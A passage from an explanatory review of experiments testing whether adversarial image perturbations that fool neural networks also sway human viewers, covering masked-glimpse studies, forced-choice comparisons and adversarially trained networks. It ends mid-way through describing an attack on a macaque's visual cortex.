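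They also put a model of the retina in front of the networks. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so someone looking at the middle of a picture would miss a change to the fine detail at its edge. The model blurred each picture increasingly towards its edges, based on measurements of macaque vision and on the viewer's distance from the screen. This kept the attack from relying on details that a person could not see.

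Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the retina model and the number of networks both mattered, but their only evidence was one cat picture that looked less like a dog without the retina model and the full set of networks. All seven researchers later worked with a larger team on a follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). In its experiments, the retina model made no reliable difference to how strongly perturbations influenced people.

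The attack worked very well on machines. Elsayed and colleagues tested the pictures on two further networks, one of them adversarially trained. Both networks labelled at least 96% of the clean photographs correctly, according to the slides of a talk by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*. The networks labelled between 6% and 17% of the attacked versions correctly.

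### A glimpse and a mask

The 38 participants worked at the researchers' institute but had no part in the team's projects. Each sat 61 cm from a screen and looked at a cross in its centre. A picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. The participant had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". Each participant completed between 140 and 950 trials.

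The random patterns, called masks, are shown because the brain keeps processing a picture after it has left the screen. Signals from the eye pass through a series of brain areas, and the later areas also send signals back to the earlier ones. This feedback may help the brain check a first impression against the details of the picture. If a mask has replaced the picture, the earlier areas are already responding to the mask when the feedback arrives, so the brain can't make this check. The ten networks had no feedback connections, so Elsayed and colleagues wanted to test human vision when it worked most like the networks.

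Participants saw pictures of four kinds, mixed together:

- **Clean** photographs, which measure how many mistakes haste alone causes.
- **Attacked** photographs, with a perturbation that pushes the picture towards the other class of the pair.
- **Flipped** photographs, with the same perturbation turned upside down before it is added. It is just as large and just as busy, but it no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the two further networks' answers on at most 1.5% of the images. If people simply found noisy pictures harder, they should do as badly on these as on the attacked ones.
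- Photographs of **neither** class, such as an aeroplane, pushed towards one class of the pair with a slightly larger limit of 40 grey levels. Both buttons are wrong. Noise can make an aeroplane harder to recognise, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat".

Elsayed and colleagues also removed photographs whose overall colour made the answer easy to guess. For instance, they removed photographs of pets on large green lawns, because those pets were almost always dogs.

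### People leaned the way the networks did

When neither button was correct, participants chose the attack's target class more than half of the time, a statistically significant difference from chance for all three pairs. The difference was largest for spiders and snakes and smallest for vegetables. The bias was clear in quick answers but not significant in slow ones.

This is the experiment's most informative result. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues objected that cats and dogs look alike when seen briefly. That could explain mistakes between cats and dogs, but it can't explain this bias. Each picture that showed neither class was equally likely to be perturbed towards either one, so any natural resemblance to a dog would help the attack as often as it hindered it. Another reviewer asked whether people had pressed the wrong button by accident, but random slips would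 move the result towards 50% and hide a bias rather than create one. The result still shows only that the perturbation influenced a forced guess. A participant who chose "dog" may have known that the picture showed an aeroplane.

When the picture showed a cat, dog or other subject that matched one of the buttons, participants made more mistakes on attacked photographs than on clean or flipped ones. The 2018 paper gives significance levels in its text but shows the error rates only in a chart. Veerabadran and colleagues reanalysed the same data and estimated that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for attacked photographs than for flipped ones. They also report a standardised effect (the average difference divided by its typical variation) of 0.66, although the formula that reproduces the values for their other experiments would give 0.47.

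By either figure, the effect on people is modest. The attack lowered the accuracy of the two further networks by at least 79 points, and Elsayed and colleagues remark in their slides that even hurried people are "much more robust" than the networks. The experiment found that a perturbation that causes large errors in a network also shifts people's answers slightly in the same direction, but it found no human equivalent of the perturbed panda that a network classifies as a gibbon.

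### Counting people instead of trials

Elsayed and colleagues also counted how many participants did worse on the attacked photographs. The sign-test column below is not in their paper.

| Pair | Participants | Less accurate on attacked than on clean | Less accurate on attacked than on flipped | Published p-value, attacked against flipped | One-sided sign test on the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
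| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 | below 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

A sign test assumes that if attacked and flipped photographs were equally hard, each participant would be as likely to do worse on one kind as on the other. Under that assumption, the chance that 22 or more of 35 participants would do worse on the attacked photographs is about 0.09. Only the result for vegetables falls below the usual threshold of 0.05.

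The published p-values are smaller than the sign test's partly because the sign test ignores how much worse each person did and gives someone with 140 trials the same weight as someone with 950. Suppose a person's 140 trials were split evenly over the four kinds of picture, with 35 attacked and 35 flipped. If this person normally gets 80% right and the attack lowers that by 6.5 points, chance will still hide or reverse the difference about a quarter of the time. The 13 people who did not do worse on attacked cats and dogs were therefore not necessarily immune.

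But the published p-values may also be too low. They come from averages over all trials, and the thousands of trials from a few dozen people are not independent, because one person's answers resemble each other, and so do different people's answers to the same picture. A few easily swayed participants or unusually effective pictures could make the average look very reliable even if new participants or pictures would show little effect.

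Across the three pairs, participants did worse on the attacked photographs in 61 of 91 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a count that high less than once in 1,000 times. They aren't quite independent, because 38 people supplied all 91, so the evidence is weaker than "p < 0.001" suggests. The effect is still probably real, since all three pairs point the same way and the pictures that belonged to neither class also support it.

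### Misleading a viewer or hiding the evidence

A perturbation can cause mistakes without suggesting a wrong answer. It might blur the muzzle that distinguishes a dog from a cat, while the upside-down version used as a control falls on the background and hides nothing important. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this objection to the 2018 experiment. When explaining a later design, they add that the left and right sides of a photograph tend to be more alike than its top and bottom, so a mirror image of the perturbation is a stricter control than an upside-down one.

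They then gave 50 people the cat-and-dog task online with no time limit. These people got 13.5% of the attacked photographs wrong, compared with 8.9% in the control condition. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hiding parts of the object may therefore explain some of the original effect. It can't easily explain the whole effect, because hiding parts of an aeroplane would not make people prefer the class the attacker had chosen.

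The same result raises doubts about the 2018 paper's assumption that the attack stops working when people have time to look. The unhurried participants made 4.6 percentage points more mistakes on attacked photographs, not far below the 6.5 points for hurried ones. The comparison is loose, since the two groups were different people with different screens, and the online group saw only one of the three pairs. But the direct evidence that a longer look makes a difference was even weaker, since it came only from the email survey about the spider. Four of the six hurried participants who saw the attacked version called it a snake, as did one of the four who saw the clean version, but none of the 13 people surveyed did. Elsayed and colleagues relied on this, and on looking at the pictures themselves, when they concluded in their slides that the effect "mostly vanishes" with a long look.

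If the researchers chose that spider because it had fooled hurried viewers so well, part of the drop might be due to chance. A reviewer had suggested repeating the task with longer and shorter time limits, which would have measured the difference properly. The published paper doesn't include this test, and no independent group seems to have repeated the original experiment with its masks, ten networks and four kinds of picture.

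### Two explanations for the unhurried viewer

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast, assuming it is real. Both start from the brain's feedback connections and its sideways connections within each area, which the ten networks lacked.

In the first explanation, feedback makes people robust. A perturbation may sway the first impression, but the brain then checks that impression against the picture and corrects it. This explanation favours the use of human vision as evidence against the inevitability theorems.

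However, a theorem whose assumptions were true would still apply to a brain that uses feedback, because such a brain is a classifier. One could write it as a longer network without feedback, in which each round of signals becomes another set of layers. Feedback might help a brain, or an engineer, to find a robust classifier, but only if one is possible for those images.

The second explanation is that unhurried people remain highly vulnerable, but to different perturbations. Changes computed on networks without feedback don't carry over to a brain that has had time to use feedback. This is compatible with Dai and Gifford's position that people are vulnerable too, but it doesn't confirm it, because a failed attack looks the same whether the target is robust or the attacker used the wrong model.

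An experiment could help separate the two explanations by computing perturbations on networks with feedback and showing people the resulting images without a time limit. If the images fooled people, the second explanation would be right. If attacks on better and better models of the brain kept failing, the first would become more plausible. Neither the 2018 experiment nor its 2023 successor used perturbations computed on a network with feedback.

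### How much feedback fits into 63 milliseconds

Both explanations also depend on the masks having removed most of the feedback, which brain researchers have reasons to doubt. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014) cites measurements in which feedback reached the next lower brain area in as little as 10 milliseconds. It accepts that people recognise clear pictures largely without feedback, but gives feedback a larger role when the object is covered or degraded. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* (2013) rejects the idea that purely feedforward processing exists. On that view, a short exposure reduces the role of feedback but never eliminates it.

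*The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (Zhaoping, 2026) provides the newest evidence on timing, using an illusion unrelated to adversarial images. A black dot and a white dot on a grey background form a tilted pair. Seen from the corner of the eye, the pair appears tilted at a right angle to its true direction. The illusion normally disappears when one looks straight at the dots.

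Zhaoping explains this by a bottleneck early in the visual system. Some cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to a mixed pair much as they would to two black or two white dots with the opposite tilt. Other cells in the same area can distinguish the two cases, but not all of their signals reach the later areas. The later areas use feedback to retrieve the missing information and rule out the false tilt in the centre of the visual field, but mostly don't do this at the edges.

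If that is right, a mask that interrupts the feedback should make the illusion appear even when people look straight at the dots. Zhaoping showed many such pairs for 10 to 100 milliseconds, followed by a mask. People saw the false tilt at exposures of about 20 milliseconds or less. In a model fitted to their answers, feedforward signals explained what people saw below 20 milliseconds, and feedback dominated above 30.

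The exposures of 63 and 71 milliseconds in the 2018 experiment are at least twice as long as that. If the same timing applied to photographs, the hurried participants had already used a good deal of feedback, but the perturbations still swayed them. That would count against the simplest form of the first explanation, in which any feedback is enough to correct the mistake.

But telling a snake from a spider may take longer than judging the tilt of two dots. In Zhaoping's account, the brain can repeat its queries until the answer is clear or the picture disappears, so a harder question would presumably need more rounds. Zhaoping calls for tests of the model on other visual tasks, and classifying adversarially altered photographs would be an interesting one.

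### Longer glimpses and different networks

The most striking later results with short exposures come from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, by three researchers at MIT. They showed online participants a picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and asked which of nine kinds of animal was in it. They computed their perturbations on several versions of the network ResNet-50, which differed only in whether and how strongly they had been adversarially trained.

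Perturbations from the ordinary version had almost no effect on people. When they came from a version hardened against ℓ2 changes of length 3, and had length 30 on a 224 by 224 picture, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When these perturbations were aimed at a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among nine. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, with a change of the same length, had no effect.

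The 2018 attack could make larger changes than this. Its limit of 32 grey levels allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 56 on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the size that Veerabadran and colleagues give. The masks also helped the attack, yet it lowered people's accuracy by only a few points. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is so large that the choice of network probably matters more than the size of the change or how long the picture is shown.

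The MIT group also varied the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds and found that it made little difference. Feedback has ample time to act in 800 milliseconds without a mask, so it evidently doesn't protect people from these perturbations. The second explanation does better because it predicts that people are vulnerable to perturbations from some more suitable model, but it seems wrong about what makes a model suitable. The hardened ResNet-50 differs from the ordinary one in its training, not in how much feedback it has, and its perturbations carry over to people while the ordinary network's do not.

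Someone who favours the first explanation can still reply that a change of length 30 may turn a picture of a dog into a fair picture of a bird, in which case there is no mistake for a longer look to correct. The MIT group's figures can't rule this out, because the group counted every departure from the original label as an error. If the reply is right, feedback could still protect people from subtler perturbations, where the picture still shows a dog.

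## Experiments with unhurried viewers

Testing whether subtler perturbations still mislead people when feedback has time to act requires longer viewing times. Since 2019, four groups of researchers have shown people adversarial pictures for longer than a masked glimpse. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they asked two different questions: whether people can guess what a machine will call a picture, and whether a perturbation changes what people see in it. Someone who looks at a photograph of a subway train and correctly guesses that a network will call it a milk can has understood something about the network, but hasn't mistaken the train for a milk can.

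### Guessing what a machine will say

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 people and asked most of them to "think like a machine". Participants knew that a network had given each picture a surprising label, and they tried to pick that label. Each picture stayed on the screen until they answered.

Five of the eight experiments used "fooling images", which are patterns that a computer has evolved until a network classifies them as objects with high confidence. One is a golden blob that the network AlexNet classifies as a bagel. The other three used altered versions of real things: handwritten digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a misleading surface texture.

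| Pictures | Choice | People who agreed with the network more often than chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | The network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| The same 48 | The network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
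| 8 patterns like television static | Which of the eight fits a given label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits | Nine digits, leaving out the original one | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| 22 photographs with a noisy corner | The network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 106 textured objects | The network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone emphasised the third column and concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly good guide to machine mistakes. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the averages in the fourth column from the same data and concluded that the agreement was weak.

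The two columns can differ so much because a small advantage over guessing, repeated over many pictures, puts most people above chance. Someone who agrees with the network on 16% of digits on average will score above the 11% expected from guessing in about nine out of ten sets of 100 digits. With 48 labels and 48 patterns, guessing gives one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing by that rule. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half or more of the patterns.

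The agreement also came from a minority of the patterns. In the first of those two experiments, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns. One of the most successful patterns looks like a chain-link fence, which is what the network called it. For three quarters of the patterns, the label people chose most often was not the network's. Zhou and Firestone had applied a looser criterion to the same answers and found that the network's label was among the five people chose most often for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance. Both figures are consistent with people noticing a colour or a curve and choosing a label that fits it.

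### Volcano, lighter, missile or table lamp

To test that explanation, Dujmović and colleagues changed the labels viewers could choose from. One pattern shows a glowing orange curve, which the network classifies as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. "Volcano" is a sensible choice when the other labels are random, but it has no advantage over "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all involve a glowing orange curve. For ten such patterns, viewers agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when they were similar, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

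Their other four experiments changed the pictures:

- For the same ten categories, they compared the patterns that people found most like the category with those that people found least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second, although the network was equally confident about both.
- Patterns evolved to look like digits to a network trained on MNIST produced agreement at or barely above chance.
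- New patterns of static, made to fool two ImageNet networks, produced agreement at chance. Not one of them did reliably better.
- Twenty patterns that fooled at least nine out of ten networks produced agreement above chance with random labels and below chance with similar ones.

Dujmović and colleagues chose the similar labels by eye so that people could no longer pick the answer from a visible feature. This makes the first experiment a good test of how people got their answers, but a strict measure of how much they share with networks. The network also had an advantage because each pattern was built for it. The last experiment partly corrects for this by using patterns that fool many networks, and people still did no better than chance against similar labels.

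The two teams disagree more about what to conclude than about the facts. Zhou and Firestone showed that people can detect some of what a network responds to, and Dujmović and colleagues showed that this is usually too little to identify the object. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognised most of the patterns. They distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Neither the label a network must choose nor the participants' answers could record this difference.

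These results do not show that people can be fooled. A fooling image doesn't start from a picture with a correct label, so viewers cannot mislabel it. The altered digits do have correct labels, but the team that made them had found that people still read the original digit. Zhou and Firestone's viewers gave a different answer only because the experiment excluded the original digit as a choice.

They also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous perturbed panda, even in a forced choice. They suggested that this may be due to the eye or the screen rather than the way people recognise objects, since the perturbation is often too small to change any pixel on a monitor. The distinction matters to vision scientists comparing brains with networks, but it doesn't affect the inevitability theorems, because there the classifier is the whole person, and a person whose eyes filter out a perturbation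 is robust to it.

### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether perturbations affect what people themselves see. To make a test as sensitive as a short glimpse but without the time limit, they altered the same photograph, for example one of an omelette, in two ways. One version shifted the classifications of a group of networks towards "cat", and the other shifted them towards "truck". Participants saw the two side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a cat. Both versions show the same omelette, so the omelette itself can't explain a consistent preference for one of them.

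The experiments used four sizes of change, with each pixel value changing by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the 255 steps. The largest limit is half of the 32 steps in the 2018 experiment with hurried viewers. In the omelette design, people chose the networks' favoured version 52% of the time at the smallest size. The bias grew with the size of the change and averaged about 6 percentage points above chance over all four sizes, which implies an average of about 57% for the three larger sizes.

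With nearly 400 participants, even the 2-point bias was statistically reliable, but it is very small. If the perturbation determined some of the choices and people guessed at random on the rest, a rate of 52% would mean that it determined 4 choices in 100. At the same perturbation size, a network that was not used to design the perturbations chose the favoured version 85.3% of the time, which by the same calculation is about 71 choices in 100.

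Veerabadran and colleagues ran three versions of the task, because each had a weakness that another could cover:

- In one, both pictures showed a cat, for example, and the networks found one of them more cat-like and the other less. The question was natural, but a perturbation might make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture.
- In another, one picture carried a perturbation towards a wrong class, and the other carried the mirror image of that perturbation. This matched the size and texture of the two changes, but one picture might still look more distorted than the other. A further test found that it did, and that people weren't basing their choices on it.
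- The omelette version used the same pair of pictures for two questions, "more like a cat" and "more like a truck", and people's choices shifted with the question. A preference for the sharper or less distorted picture would have produced the same choice both times.

The third result is hard to explain unless the perturbations carry some information about cats and trucks and people are sensitive to it, though not necessarily aware of it. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), two members of the team report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

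These choices aren't errors, because neither omelette is a cat, and picking the one with traces of a cat in it is, if anything, a good answer. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single pictures and asked what was in them, people made relatively few mistakes even at 16 steps. So the experiment shows a shift in forced comparisons, but no change in how people would label either picture.

The inevitability theorems are about changes of label, but a comparison can reveal effects much too weak to change a label. The bias proves that perturbations computed on networks have some effect on people, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how far an ordinary photograph is from the nearest image that people would label differently.

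Veerabadran and colleagues also found a clue about which perturbations affect people most. They compared perturbations from convolutional networks with those from self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of an image directly. When people were asked which of two pictures looked more like the target, they clearly favored the pictures perturbed using self-attention networks. These perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and the networks relied somewhat more on shape.

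### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports far larger effects. It is the published version of *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, the MIT study in which perturbations of ℓ2 length 30 from an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers, while those from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

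The likely reason is that an attacker can greatly raise an ordinary network's score for "frog" with fine patterns that people ignore, without adding anything that looks like a frog. Adversarial training makes a network resist the smallest of these changes. The network that worked best had been trained to withstand changes of ℓ2 length 3, and to make it classify a picture as a frog, the attacker has to alter features that people use too, such as outlines and markings. Researchers say such a network has "perceptually aligned gradients", meaning that the direction that increases its score for a class also makes the picture look more like that class to a person.

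Two findings fit this explanation. A network trained against weaker attacks, of length 1, was a poorer guide to human perception. The similarity also extends to the brain. Several studies, including *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) from the same laboratory, have used adversarially trained networks to design images that change activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. However, training against stronger attacks, of length 10, produced perturbations that disrupted people's answers less than those of the same size from the network trained at length 3.

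The match between people and these networks is also incomplete. To cause the same amount of disruption, Gaziv and colleagues typically needed perturbations about twice as large for people as for a second, separately trained copy of the network.

Viewers in this study could take as long as they wanted to choose an answer, but they saw each picture for less than a second. In the test of viewing times up to 800 milliseconds, a longer look gave people little protection, but that test used only some of the pictures and a smaller change, of length 20, according to a supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

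### A mistake or a new picture

Gaziv and colleagues chose a length of 30 as the upper end of the range in which people were supposed to be stable. In a control test, they added random noise of that length to photographs. People got 13.4% of the noisy pictures and 11.6% of the clean ones wrong, a difference well within the margin of error. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a change of 30 is less than a quarter of that distance.

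But tolerance of random noise is weak evidence of what an attacker can do with a change of the same size. A change of length 30 is almost as large as Dai and Gifford's outline drawing needs, so an attacker can use it to draw something.

The experiments suggest that this is roughly what the adversarially trained network did. When Gaziv and colleagues started from pure static and perturbed it toward a particular animal, people chose that animal 70% of the time, compared with 60% when the starting image was a photograph of another animal. Static contains no animal to misperceive, so whatever made people answer "bird" had to come from the perturbation. However, the pictures made from static were unconvincing for some animals, and people had to pick one of nine animals whatever they saw.

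*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used the same method in reverse to help people, altering photographs so that an adversarially trained network became more confident of the correct class. People then made fewer mistakes in a task with 16 kinds of animal, and their accuracy rose with the size of the changes, the largest of which had an ℓ2 length of 20. Standard methods of improving contrast and lighting changed the pictures more but did not help.

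They then taught beginners to tell apart four species of moth, several kinds of skin lesion, and benign and precancerous colon tissue. In most of these tasks, they gave the categories arbitrary Greek names so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. One group practised on random, unaltered pictures. The other began with pictures that the network rated as easy, altered to bring out the features of their category, and moved on to harder and less altered ones. Both groups then took a test on new, unaltered pictures. The second group beat chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than the first group's, and it finished the same number of practice trials in 20% to 23% less time. For example, if the first group had scored 55% on the four moths, where guessing gives 25%, a gain of this size would put the second group between 65% and 77%.

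Part of that gain may come from starting with easy pictures rather than from the perturbations. Still, a perturbation that merely tricked people into the right answer would prepare them poorly for unaltered pictures. In the altered photographs of one moth species, the wing spots were visibly larger, and real members of the species have these spots and can be recognised by them. If the same method can emphasise the markings of the right moth, it can presumably add the markings of a wrong animal.

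So the 90% figure most plausibly means that many of the altered pictures really show something else, or a mixture of two animals, and that people described them reasonably well. Scores based on the original label can't prove this or show that people made mistakes.

The result still weakens the argument from human vision against the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues. The theorem counts any change of answer, right or wrong, so the argument relies on people's answers being stable. Fawzi and colleagues' estimate for CIFAR-10 concerned changes of a tenth of an image's ℓ2 length. On a mid-grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 30 is about 15% of the image's length, and the change of 20 in the viewing-time test is about 10%. People's answers are clearly not stable at these sizes. The comparison with CIFAR-10 is rough, since the pictures are larger and the categories are different.

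### The sizes on one scale

These studies state their sizes in different norms, which makes it hard to see how they compare. A common unit is the average change per pixel value, here in steps of 255. "Average" means the root mean square: square all the changes, take their mean, and take its square root. An ℓ2 length of 30 spread over the 150,528 values of a picture then comes to

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\times 255\;\approx\;0.077\times 255\;\approx\;20\ \text{steps}.$$

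For an ℓ∞ limit, the average can't exceed the limit. If the attacker changes only a share of the pixels, the average is largest when each changed pixel goes from black to white or white to black. All the figures in the third column are therefore upper bounds.

| Experiment | Stated limit | Average change per value (steps of 255) | Result | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone, digits | Up to 14% of pixels | At most 95 | 16% agreement with the network (guessing: 11%) | A guess about a machine |
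| Zhou and Firestone, noisy corner | About 2% of pixels | At most 36 | 73% agreement (guessing: 50%) | A guess about a machine |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs, smallest change | ℓ∞ of 2/255 | At most 2 | 52% chose the favoured picture (guessing: 50%) | A shift in a forced comparison |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs, largest change | ℓ∞ of 16/255 | At most 16 | A larger bias, but few errors on single pictures | A shift in a forced comparison |
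| Veerabadran and colleagues, cats and dogs, no time limit | ℓ∞ of 32/255 | At most 32 | 13.5% errors (control: 8.9%) | Wrong answers, possibly because the change hides details |
| Gaziv and colleagues, ordinary network | ℓ2 of 30 | At most 20 | Almost no effect | None |
| Gaziv and colleagues, adversarially trained network | ℓ2 of 30 | At most 20 | About 90% of answers left the original class | Probably a change in what the picture shows |
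| Talbot and colleagues, animals | ℓ2 of up to 20 | At most 13, if the pictures are 224 by 224 | Fewer errors | The same animal, shown more clearly |

The row for cats and dogs with no time limit is the only one in which unhurried people gave wrong answers about pictures that probably still show the original animal.

The average also does not show how a change is distributed. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, no value can move by more than 16 steps, so the attacker can only add a faint texture to the picture. Under an ℓ2 limit of 30, the attacker can leave most of the picture unchanged. If only a tenth of the values change, each can move by about 62 steps, which is enough to draw a visible eye or beak.

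None of these experiments refutes the crocodile conjecture of Wichmann and Geirhos, which limits the change in each pixel value to 0.01, or about 2.5 steps. The smallest perturbations of Veerabadran and colleagues stay within that limit, but they only biased people's choices when they compared images. The changes that made people name a different animal were, on average, nearly eight times that limit.

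A perturbation can also be plain to see and still barely reduce people's accuracy. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people identified photographs from ten classes with a geometric pattern laid over them. The researchers chose the version of the pattern that was most successful against some of their networks. The participants' average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty. The test was small, with six people and 25 photographs per level, but its result agrees with the null result for ordinary networks. What a perturbation adds to the picture seems to matter more to people than how large it is.

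### Where adversarially trained networks differ from people

If adversarially trained networks shared people's borders between categories, an attacker could search a network for pictures that fool it and be confident that they would fool people too. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether the networks share those borders. They used an image generator that could blend two classes, such as a lion and a race car, and searched for pictures that one network confidently placed in the first class and another in the second. With four networks and eight classes, they made 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit.

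People mostly agreed with each other. The majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time. Each of the four networks predicted individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make its answer differ from another network's, which Reznik and colleagues describe as approximately at chance.

That figure is less bad than it sounds, because the two networks being compared always give opposite answers to these pictures. Every human answer therefore agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be close to 50% whatever people say. The more informative result is that none of the four stood out. If one of them had shared people's borders between categories, people would have agreed with it nearly every time. Instead, each network disagreed with a fairly clear human consensus about half of the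 time.

Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which had no part in making the pictures, give a fairer measure. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants' answers matched each other's 81.3% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the networks were a little more than halfway from chance to human agreement. The pictures were chosen because similar networks classify them differently, so these networks would presumably do better on ordinary photographs.

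These blended pictures are not small changes to photographs, so they don't measure how easily people can be fooled. But they help explain how perturbations from one network can sway people so strongly even though the network and people still differ. An attack on a network can work on people even if the network shares only some of their borders. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their results as lower bounds, since a better model of human vision might find changes that are smaller or that work on more pictures.

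The borders between categories also differ from person to person, and Gaziv and colleagues leave open which perturbations would work on everyone. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the idea that people will disagree about pictures that lie on a network's border between two categories. It reports that a network can be fitted to these individual differences with a limited number of human answers. An attacker who could fit a network to one viewer would have a better guide to that viewer's borders than any of the networks in the earlier experiments.

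## Whether people have been tested as hard as machines

The attacks tested on people so far are weak by the standards of machine learning. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient gives a white-box attacker 150,528 numbers at every step, and Athalye and colleagues took between 100 and 10,000 steps per image. A person who chooses between two buttons gives the experimenter at most one bit of information per trial. The hurried viewers in the experiments by Elsayed and colleagues completed at most 950 trials each, and the researchers did not use their answers to design the perturbations.

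Perhaps people seem robust only because nobody has attacked them properly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe the general problem in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A classifier is robust on an image if no successful perturbation exists within the size limit, but in practice testers can only report that their attacks didn't find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and it can be well above the true value. A tester who had only perturbations transferred from other networks would have overestimated the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by 18 percentage points. Nearly all tests on people also rely on transferred perturbations.

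Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are "nowhere near as robust as human vision". They then make a more careful claim, that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. Only the second claim has much experimental support.

Their own main comparison is also unequal. Starting from random static, they searched for images that a network confidently classifies as a cat, and found that these spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 images. Real photographs of one class spread over about 10 by the same measure, but nobody ran the search on a person. People still say "cat" when every pixel value of a cat photograph has a little random noise, and such noise can move the picture in all 3,072 directions. Photographs alone therefore understate how many dimensions the human category spans.

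### Defences that seemed sound

Before February 2018, the seven defences that Athalye and colleagues went on to break had the same kind of evidence in their favour that human vision has now: attackers had tried and failed. It turned out that the defences had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. They did this in three ways, each of which has a counterpart in the brain:

- Some, like the image filter described earlier, had no usable derivative, and the attack had to approximate one. An experimenter can't compute a gradient through a brain either, and has to use a network as an approximation.
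- Some changed the image or the network at random, so that a gradient computed once was misleading. The remedy was to average over many random draws. People's answers also vary, but averaging them takes many trials.
- Some passed the image through a long loop of computations, in which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues rewrote the problem in variables that avoided the loop. The brain's feedback connections form loops too, and nobody knows how to rewrite those.

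This precedent shows that failed attacks can mislead, but it doesn't make human vision likely to fail in the same way. Researchers keep the designs that pass their tests, so if a test is flawed, they tend to keep designs that pass because of the flaw. Nobody selected human vision for passing tests with transferred perturbations.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that a good score is due to a poor attack. With no limit on size, for instance, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. Similarly, an optimised attack should beat a crude one, but attacks on people have failed this check. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, altered photographs of monkey faces to make people call them human. At the largest size they tried, blending in a suitably stretched and shifted human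 face worked 77% of the time. Perturbations of the same size computed using 14 networks were generally ineffective.

One result in people resembles a machine defence that seems to work until someone tries a better attack. If Gaziv and colleagues had tested only perturbations from an ordinary network, people's answers would have seemed stable at an ℓ2 length of 30, but perturbations of that length from an adversarially trained network changed them.

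### A direct attack on a monkey's visual cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closest to attacking a brain directly, in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They recorded from a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Electrodes at 21 sites picked up the activity of small groups of neurons while the monkey looked at a fixed point and pictures appeared for a tenth of a second each.

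The attack ran in a daily cycle:

1. Guo and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and gave it 21 outputs, one to predict the response of each site.
2. For each picture and site, they computed the perturbation that should change the predicted response most.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for about five hours.
4. They retrained the network on the recorded responses and started again the next day with new pictures.

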